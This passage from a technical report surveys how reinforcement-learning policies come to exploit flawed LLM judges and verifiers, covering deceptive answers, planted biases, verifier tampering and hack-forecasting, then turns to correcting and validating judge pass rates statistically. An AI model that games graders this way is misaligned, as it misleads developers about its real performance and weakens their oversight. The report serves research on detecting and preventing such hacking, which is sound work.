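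The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. Removing hard problems would be a poor remedy, since those are the ones the policy still has to learn. Changing the order of the problems might be easier. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied coding tasks with known loopholes and found that training on easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orders. They suggest that this order leaves hard problems concentrated late in training, when correct answers are too rare to compete with the hacks.

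### What exposure leaves out

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, a second exploit took hold, in one case only 10 steps after the first. Each time, the judge accepted the second exploit more often than the first. Once most answers in a group use the same exploit, an answer must score higher than those answers to gain an advantage, so the judge's false-positive rate matters more than it did at the start.

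The training set-up also affects when hacking becomes widespread. In *SimHack*, policies that hacked more often at the start did not always reach widespread hacking sooner. Sampling more answers per prompt could make it happen sooner, probably because the policy had more chances to produce a rare hack. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from ten runs of a small model how each result changes the policy's later behavior. For eight new set-ups with a larger model, its forecast of when half the answers would be hacks was off by 11.3%. Forecasts from five actual runs of each set-up were off by 23.5%, because repeated runs vary so much. Problem orders chosen using the simulator delayed hacking by 96.6% compared with four ordinary ones, so training could run almost twice as long.

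A policy may also learn to exploit a judge's flaw because the behavior the judge favors tends to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues planted biases in rubric judges and found that policies exploited a preference for certain words at step 116, but a preference for self-praise only at step 478. Early in training, answers with the favored words were slightly more likely to be good, while self-praise was more common in bad answers. In two of their eight settings, the policy never exploited the bias, perhaps because it rarely produced the favored behavior.

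The main weakness of the exposure test is that it relies on a list of patterns drawn up in advance. Nobody could have counted the deception in the Meta experiment beforehand, because it was not a stock phrase, and the wrong answers that fooled judges in the school-maths experiment looked like ordinary attempts. Lyu and colleagues' evidence comes from one small policy, planted flaws and 14 patterns that researchers already knew about. All 12 main runs with exploitation also started from just three policies.

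Rare patterns are a problem even when they are on the list. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 sampled answers, its exposure could still be as high as 0.19. At that exposure, extending the fitted curve far beyond its data would put exploitation at around step 1,600, which is after these experiments ended but which a longer training run could reach.

### Making the judge harder to fool

The most direct remedy is to train a verifier on answers designed to fool it. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled these fragments as wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples. The new verifier accepted 0.1% of empty answers on average and agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did. It also rejected answers that were only punctuation, which the added examples did not include.

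However, most of the improvement came from ordinary verifier training. A verifier trained on the 160,000 examples alone accepted 1.1% of empty answers, down from 12.6% for the untrained model. The extra examples mainly helped in the worst cases, where acceptance fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. These tests are also static, so they don't show which other mistakes a policy might exploit during training.

Whether a verifier writes out its reasoning may also affect how easily a model can exploit it. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with xVerify, a verifier that gives only a verdict, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. They argue that a fake answer can steer a verifier's written reasoning, which xVerify doesn't produce. In the Meta experiment, by contrast, judges without reasoning were easier to exploit, but they scored open-ended answers without a reference answer, a task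 that requires much more reasoning.

Rule-based checks resist this kind of manipulation best. In Huang and colleagues' tests, more than 99% of the answers these checks accepted were correct. But they also rejected an average of 14% of correct answers, usually because of an unexpected format, and more than half of the correct answers to general science questions. Having a model recheck the rejected answers recovers some of the correct ones but reintroduces the model's flaws, as the fine-tuned verifier showed. Rules can still block specific patterns for any judge. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, added a general style check after its agent learned to overwhelm an LLM judge with code-like text, and the check stopped the hacking in later experiments.

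Blocking one pattern may only lead the policy to exploit another. In two of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a rule rejected the pattern that the policy had exploited first without the rule. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

Developers can also search for flaws automatically. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes that, before training, developers test a verifier's software on many generated inputs and compare its verdicts with those of a stricter version. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) uses one AI agent to look for ways to earn reward without doing the task and another to repair the flaws the first one finds. Its method also runs the verifier in a separate workspace so that the agent being graded can't tamper with it. These searches can add flaws to the list, and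 exposure could then help a developer decide which to fix first.

### Updating the judge during training

If a judge stays fixed, a policy can exploit its mistakes for as long as training continues. In *Cooper* (2025), the accuracy of a policy trained against a fixed reward model fell from 58% to below 52% on a maths test around step 120, while its reward jumped to nearly 1. When the researchers updated the reward model alongside the policy, accuracy kept rising and finished at 58.05%. Updating the reward model prevented the collapse, but the final accuracy was hardly better than the best reached with the fixed one.

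*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tests penalties that are updated during training on counseling and creative writing, where no program can check the answers. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's answers and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favor. It can add one new habit at a time to a list of penalties. A smaller judge checks every answer for all the habits on the list, and each one it finds subtracts 0.5 from the reward.

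| Task and benchmark | Training | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling (MindEval) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling (MindEval) | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing (EQ-Bench) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing (EQ-Bench) | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the policy learned to start about 60% of counseling replies with "Okay" and to use the word "galactic" in almost every story. No developer would have put "galactic" on a list of flaws before training, so watching the policy's output can catch flaws that an earlier audit would miss. When Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, the policy still hacked it.

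The penalties slowed the decline but didn't stop it, since the final scores were still below the best scores. The method also needs a model that can recognize bad habits. A deception good enough to fool a strong judge could also fool the model that writes the penalties.

### A check the policy never sees

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no one can tell from training records alone which accepted answers are wrong. For example, a verifier that checks only the last two digits of a number also accepts wrong answers that end in the correct two digits. The recorded prompts, answers, verdicts and rewards would be the same if every accepted answer were correct. A monitor therefore needs some information about correctness from a source outside the records, such as a person, a fuller test or another model.

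In one experiment, a small model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of each answer, and each prompt contained a wrong answer whose last two digits were correct. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

Moya and colleagues then audited some accepted answers for full correctness and used the mistakes to make the model less likely to give similar answers. They designed the correction to change the overall acceptance rate as little as possible, so that it would replace wrong accepted answers with right ones. Accuracy rose to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

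The task had a single, simple trick, so the model could learn from a few audits to avoid it everywhere. Audits of open-ended work would be less informative and far more expensive. If the judge accepted half of the 1.2 million answers in the earlier example of a training run, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers would take 150,000 expert verdicts and cost $3.75 million.

A developer who only wants to know when to stop training needs far fewer verdicts. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint, which was enough to show the reward diverging from real performance. Having experts grade 1,000 answers would cost $25,000 per checkpoint. Verdicts used for this monitoring should stay out of training, because a policy that learns from them can start to exploit their errors too.

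Warning signs may appear before a model's behavior changes. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) probes a model during training with a set of known hacks. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of answers were hacks, those with high probe scores were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later. Checkpoints that were already hacking 15% to 30% of the time but had low probe scores were hacking only 25% of the time after the same number of steps.

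### Using prompt optimisation to expose hacks

Prompt optimisation can exploit a judge, as it did in Wahi's contract-review loops, but it produces instructions that people can read. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) uses these instructions to find out what behaviour a flawed reward encourages.

They tested three flawed rewards. The first gave higher scores to a wrong answer whenever the question contained a hint pointing to it. The second gave higher scores for agreeing with delusions, but only if the user seemed to trust AI. In the third, models had to criticise their own word puzzles, and honest criticism could lower their score. Instructions that led to frequent hacking usually described the strategy openly. Models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned the strategy less consistently in their written reasoning.

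Deleting the offending instructions reduced hacking and improved performance on the intended task. Developers can't edit a trained model's weights so easily. They can also use the optimised instructions to find flaws to fix before training starts, such as accidental hints in the questions.

Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts by the model as prompt optimisation, so trying prompt optimisation first adds relatively few. But it can miss hacks. On two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. The optimising models also seemed to avoid suggesting hacks until Biddulph and Carroll asked for them explicitly. And optimised instructions may omit a hack that the model already uses without being told to. In an early version of the word puzzle, the model rarely criticised itself whatever its instructions were, so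 the optimised instructions did not need to mention that hack.

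## How should a judge be validated and its scores corrected?

A judge's errors are easier to correct in evaluation than in training. If nobody optimizes against the judge, its errors stay fairly stable across batches of similar answers, so a developer can measure them on a labeled sample and subtract them from the result. This works only if the sample is large enough and contains the kinds of answers the judge gets wrong.

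### What 15 or 25 labels can show

Many recent papers check their judges on very few labels. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave AI agents machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut, and two LLM judges decided which of 1,258 runs had cheated. The researchers compared the judges with people on 25 clear cases, and each judge agreed with the people on 19. In their study of prompt optimisation, Biddulph and Carroll checked each judge on 15 items per task. In contrast, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) had people label 100 outputs from each of nine models. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's formula because it works for small samples.

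| Check | Labels matched | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biddulph and Carroll, judge of agreement with delusions, first annotator | 12 of 15 | 80% | 55% to 93% |
| *BAITBENCH*, either judge | 19 of 25 | 76% | 57% to 89% |
| Invented example | 88 of 100 | 88% | 80% to 93% |
| *Hatebench* | 788 of 900 | 88% | 85% to 90% |

A judge that matches 12 of 15 labels could be as good as an expert or barely better than a coin flip. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many labels.

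Other evidence gave both small checks some support. Prasad and colleagues chose difficult cases, so 76% probably understates their judges' accuracy, and a third judge from another company labeled a similar share of runs as cheating. Biddulph and Carroll had two annotators and 120 items, and their judges matched the annotators in 211 of the 240 comparisons. They also had a stronger model do one judge's job, and it disagreed with the original judge on 4.2% of the optimised prompts but 18.0% of the models' written reasoning. One of the researchers reviewed eight of these disagreements and sided with the stronger model in five.

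Even a large sample can mislead if it contains few failures. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a program to look up citations models had written and an LLM judge to re-examine those the program could not confirm. The combined system agreed with hand-checked labels 96% of the time, above the 90% threshold set in advance. A breakdown by type of verdict was more informative, because a judge that called every citation real could have had an equally high agreement rate.

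| Verdict | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge overruled the program and called the citation real | 43 of 45 | 85% to 99% |
| Judge called the citation fabricated | 48 of 60 | 68% to 88% |
| Program called the citation real, so the judge never saw it | 12 of 20 | 39% to 78% |

The weakest verdicts came from the program, and the researchers responded by having the judge re-examine that group too.

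*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found the same problem when LLM judges screened BLiMP, a test made of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, for faulty pairs. About 5% of the pairs were faulty, so a judge that approved every pair would have agreed with the human majority about 95% of the time. The LLM judges agreed with the majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did, but they found only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person found 47%.

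A developer should therefore plan the number of bad answers in the sample as well as its total size. Estimating a false-positive rate of 30% to within about 6 points takes 200 bad answers. If one answer in ten is bad, finding that many means labeling about 2,000 answers chosen at random.

The labels used to test a judge must also differ from those used to write its prompt. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends refining the prompt until the judge's verdicts match people's, then testing the judge on new inputs. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) used 540 labeled items for tuning and held back 108. If a judge matched 80% of those 108, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way.

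### Correcting a pass rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect screening tests, and Rogan and Gladen published a standard correction in 1978. For a judge, sensitivity (*Se*) is the share of good answers it accepts, and specificity (*Sp*) is the share of bad answers it rejects, or 1 minus the false-positive rate. If a share θ of answers is good, the judge will pass

$$q = \theta \cdot Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp)$$

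Solving for θ gives the true pass rate:

$$\theta = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Suppose a judge with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity passes 70% of a model's answers. The true pass rate is (0.70 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.40/0.65, or about 62%. The raw score is 8 points too high because the judge wrongly accepts more answers than it wrongly rejects.

The correction is only as good as the measured error rates. If the 70% specificity comes from 20 bad answers, its 95% interval runs from 48% to 85%, and the corrected pass rate could be from 42% to 69%. With 200 bad answers, that range narrows to 57% to 65%. Both ranges ignore uncertainty about the sensitivity, so the real ones are wider. The division also magnifies any error in the raw score, here by a factor of about 1.5. For a judge close to random guessing, the denominator is close to zero and the result is useless.

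### When error rates differ between models

The formula can make a comparison worse if the judge's error rates depend on which model's answers it is grading. Suppose the judge has a specificity of 70% on model A's answers but only 50% on model B's, because B's wrong answers are more fluent. Suppose also that A's true pass rate is 60% and B's is 55%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 60% | 55% |
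| Judge's raw pass rate | 69% | 75% |
| Corrected with the error rates measured on A | 60% | 69% |

B's raw lead of 6 points grows to 9 after the correction, even though A is better.

*BAITBENCH* suggests such differences are common. Its two judges agreed on 97.8% of GPT-5.4's runs but only 87.2% of Gemini 3 Flash's. On the task where the right answers were random coin flips, one judge flagged cheating in 8 of Gemini's 60 runs and the other in 20. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 4 and 6. These disagreements don't show which judge is wrong, but at least one must make more mistakes on Gemini's runs than on GPT-5.4's.

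The safest solution is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each model, as *Hatebench* allows. The *Hatebench* judge wrongly labeled 58 outputs as hateful and missed 19 hateful ones, so its mistakes don't cancel out. But with only 100 labels per model, the confidence intervals are wide, especially for error rates estimated from only the good or only the bad outputs.

*LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a cheaper approach. It uses human labels for a few models' outputs to estimate each judge's bias, then corrects the judges' scores for a new model. With five labeled datasets, the largest error was 1.2 percentage points, half that of the best panel of 14 models. The correction works only if the new model's mistakes resemble those of the models whose outputs were labeled, which is least certain for a model trained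 in a new way.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids assuming anything about the judge's error rates. Angelopoulos, who now runs Arena, Bates and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a general way to combine many machine predictions with a few reliable measurements. For a pass rate, the judge grades all *N* answers, and people label *n* answers chosen at random from the same set:

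$$\hat{\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{judge}_i}_{\text{judge's pass rate}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (\text{human}_j - \text{judge}_j)}_{\text{correction from the labels}}$$

Suppose the judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers. On a random 400 of them, it passes 71% and people pass 62%. The judge's pass rate is 9 points too high on those 400, so subtracting 9 points from 70% gives an estimate of 61% for the whole set.

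A bad judge makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the human labels are correct and the labeled answers are a random sample of the evaluated model's answers. Using labels for another model's answers would bring back the problem in the last table.

The table compares the methods for the judge in the earlier example, where sensitivity is 95%, specificity is 70% and the true pass rate is 62%.

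| Method | Margin of error (95%) | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 verdicts from the judge | ±0.9 points | 8 points too high |
| 400 human labels | ±4.8 points | None |
| Both, combined by the formula | ±3.8 points | None |

Using the judge alone gives the narrowest margin of error, but the estimate is wrong. Combining the judge's verdicts with the 400 labels narrows the margin from 4.8 points, which the labels give on their own, to 3.8. Without the judge, the developer would need about 640 labels to get the same margin. A later version of the method can do slightly better by giving the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative.

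### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

With the best weighting and unlimited free verdicts, the judge cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. A correlation of 0.7 cuts it by a factor of about two and a correlation of 0.9 by about five.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of labels needed, no matter how the judge's bias is corrected. In the simplest case, each question has two possible answers and the judge grades by comparing the model's answer with its own. Its verdict is then right exactly when its own answer is right, so a judge that is worse than the model at the task gives fewer correct verdicts than the model gives correct answers.

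A short calculation shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers a share *p* of questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are right equally often. The judge is most informative if all its mistakes are good answers that it rejects, because then every answer it accepts is good. In that case

$$\rho^2 = \frac{2p-1}{2p} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1-\rho^2} = 2p$$

Since *p* can't exceed 1, the factor can't exceed 2. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the best possible factor is 1.8. If the judge's mistakes are split evenly between good and bad answers, it is only 1.25, so a developer who would have needed 400 labels still needs 320. Dorner and colleagues tested the methods on real models and found savings smaller than the theoretical limit.

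The limit matters most when a lab evaluates a new model that is better than any available judge. It doesn't apply if the judge is more accurate than the model, perhaps because it has a reference answer or can run the code it is grading. Even then, the savings can be modest. The judge in the earlier example is right 85% of the time, compared with 62% for the model, but its best possible factor is about 1.9.

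### Validation protocols

Researchers and companies have proposed several standard procedures for checking a judge. One of them, the minimum protocol of Norman and colleagues, has five steps. The developer reports kappa alongside raw agreement, shows the judge each pair in both orders, and repeats the test at least three times with response caching turned off. The developer must also test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers. Finally, if the judge's test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, the developer checks that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

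This protocol costs little because it can use existing public labels. It would have detected Qwen 3 8B's position bias and Llama 3.3 70B's weakness on questions with objectively correct answers. But a judge that passes every step can still fail at the developer's own task, and the protocol sets no minimum for kappa or for the number of labels. The threshold for position bias is also lenient, since a judge that picks the first answer 59% of the time would pass.

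*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a judge can replace a human annotator. At least three people label the same sample of items. The developer sets aside one person and checks, item by item, whether that person or the judge comes closer to the others' labels. A tie counts as a win for both. The judge beats that person if its share of wins is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin. The developer repeats this for each person, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

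The margin allows for the judge being cheaper than human annotators. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers, so a judge can pass while being somewhat worse than an expert. An advantage of the test is that a judge fails unless the data show it is good enough, so a small sample makes passing harder. Its weakness is that it treats the other annotators' labels as correct and counts every item equally. The judges that screened BLiMP agreed with the human majority more often than a single person did (95% for one panel of models, against 87% for a person), so they could well have passed despite missing most of the faulty pairs.

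Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges in October 2026. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), the company recommends scoring the same output several times and treating large swings in the score as a sign that the rubric is ambiguous. It also recommends comparing the judge with human experts using chance-corrected measures such as kappa, which expose lenient judges. Finally, it recommends using several judges, either by giving each one criterion or by having at least two models grade the same output.

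Feuer and colleagues found that one general impression seemed to decide every score, so it is sensible to give each criterion to a separate judge. Google also suggests that comparing models can help teams notice deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review. A growing gap between two judges is a useful warning, but continued agreement is weak evidence that both are right, because models share many errors.

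Some checks need no human labels. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. The researchers looked for missing or constant scores, compared small local judges with two commercial ones, and tested whether judges favored their own model family. These checks exposed answers that had been cut off and one commercial judge whose reports of invented facts no other judge supported. Dropping unusable judges early saves expert time. But a local judge passed the comparison if the test detected no difference between its agreement with the commercial judges and their agreement with each other, and a noisy test makes differences harder to detect. The researchers acknowledge that passing doesn't show the judges are equivalent, and they propose a final comparison with experts but haven't carried it out.

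| Protocol | Human labels needed | Would catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | None beyond public benchmarks | Position bias, unstable verdicts, weakness on objective questions | Errors specific to the developer's task |
| Calderon and colleagues | Three or more people on the same items | A judge clearly worse than the available annotators | Rare failures, mistakes that people share |
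| Google | Expert labels on a test set | Ambiguous rubrics, lenient judges | Errors shared by all the judges |
| DeShong and colleagues, stages completed so far | None | Broken output, favoritism towards a model family | Errors shared by all the judges |

None of these protocols directly estimates how far a model's score is from the truth. To estimate that error, a developer needs labels on a random sample of the model's own answers.

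### How judges age

A validation result can become outdated when the models being graded change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on pairs of answers from older, weaker models to difficult maths problems, then tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. All nine combinations of base model and training method did worse on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

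Part of that drop could arise because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. To separate the causes, the researchers trained new judges on the newer answers. These scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on newer answers than the judges trained on older ones, so outdated training explains at least part of the drop. The new judges were still usable on older answers, where they scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the original judges.

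A prompted judge needs the same kind of check. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) rechecked its judge on 105 representative answers and 45 difficult ones when it added five newer models. When a newer version replaced one of those models, the researchers labeled another 21 answers. This is good practice, but a judge that matched all 21 labels could still have a true accuracy as low as 85%.

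The judge itself can also change, because vendors update hosted models, sometimes without notice. Norman and colleagues warn that their results describe only a five-week period in 2026. The collapse of MagicSchool's pass rate after an upgrade was easy to notice, but a shift of 3 points would be hard to spot and could look like a real change in the product.

The best way to detect changes in a judge is to save a set of answers and rerun the judge on them regularly. Because the answers stay the same, any change in scores beyond ordinary run-to-run noise must come from the judge or its settings. Open-weight judges don't change if the developer keeps the same files and software. The developer also needs fresh labels, because rerunning a judge on saved answers can't show whether it has trouble with new kinds of answers.

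Netflix uses a judge to check one-line explanations of why a viewer might like a title. Tests of the system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), people regrade about 300 a week, and Netflix retunes the judge if its verdicts drift from theirs. Another model checks whether the judge rejected an explanation for the same reason a person gave. People approve every change to the rubric and can restore the previous version. Netflix hasn't published figures on how much this improves its service, but the sample size is reasonable. If the judge normally agrees with people 90% of the time, a sample of 300 has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so a drop to 85% would usually show up within a week.

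### A validation plan for one judge

Suppose a company wants to know whether version B of its customer-support assistant is better than version A. It has 10,000 answers from each version and an LLM judge that passes or fails each answer based on the company's policies. Support specialists provide labels at $25 per label, the expert rate assumed earlier.

| Step | Answers | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
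| Three specialists independently label the same answers | 100 | 300 | $7,500 |
| Tune the judge's prompt | 200 | 200 | $5,000 |
| Label 400 random answers from each version | 800 | 800 | $20,000 |
| Label 50 new answers a month for six months | 300 | 300 | $7,500 |
| Total | 1,400 | 1,600 | $40,000 |

The judge's 20,000 verdicts would cost about $200 at one cent each, so people account for nearly the whole budget.

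Before paying for labels, the company looks for missing scores, runs the judge several times on the same answers, and checks that its verdicts change when an answer is edited to make it wrong. Then the specialists label the first 100 answers. If they often disagree, the company rewrites the rubric and repeats this step, because no judge can match a standard that the specialists don't share. The company then tunes the judge's prompt on the next 200 answers, freezes it, and runs the alternative annotator test on the first 100.

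The 800 random answers provide the main result. The company writes down in advance that it will switch to B only if B's corrected pass rate is clearly higher. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, all 10,000 answers | 70% | 75% |
| Judge's pass rate, labeled sample | 71% | 75% |
| Specialists' pass rate, labeled sample | 62% | 58% |
| Corrected pass rate | 61% | 58% |

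The judge wrongly rejected 12 of the labeled answers from each version, but wrongly accepted 48 from A and 80 from B. B led by 5 points on the judge's verdicts alone, so the company would have switched to it. After the correction, A leads by 3 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so the company can't tell which version is better and keeps A.

Measuring the difference to within 3 points would take almost 1,800 labels per version, or about $70,000 more. Fewer labels would be enough if both versions had answered the same questions and the specialists had labeled the answers in pairs, because differences in question difficulty would largely cancel out. The company could instead read the 80 bad answers from B that the judge accepted, find what they have in common, and fix either B or the rubric. If it changes the rubric, it needs a new random sample to measure the judge's errors again.

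After that, the company reruns the judge every month on the 800 labeled answers, which costs about $8. Each month's 50 new labels would reveal only a large change, because their margin of error is about 8 points at 90% agreement, but the six months together provide 300 labels. A new version of the assistant needs its own 400 labels. If the company later wants to train the assistant with the judge's verdicts, it also needs an exposure audit, because the labels cover only the answers the assistant writes now.
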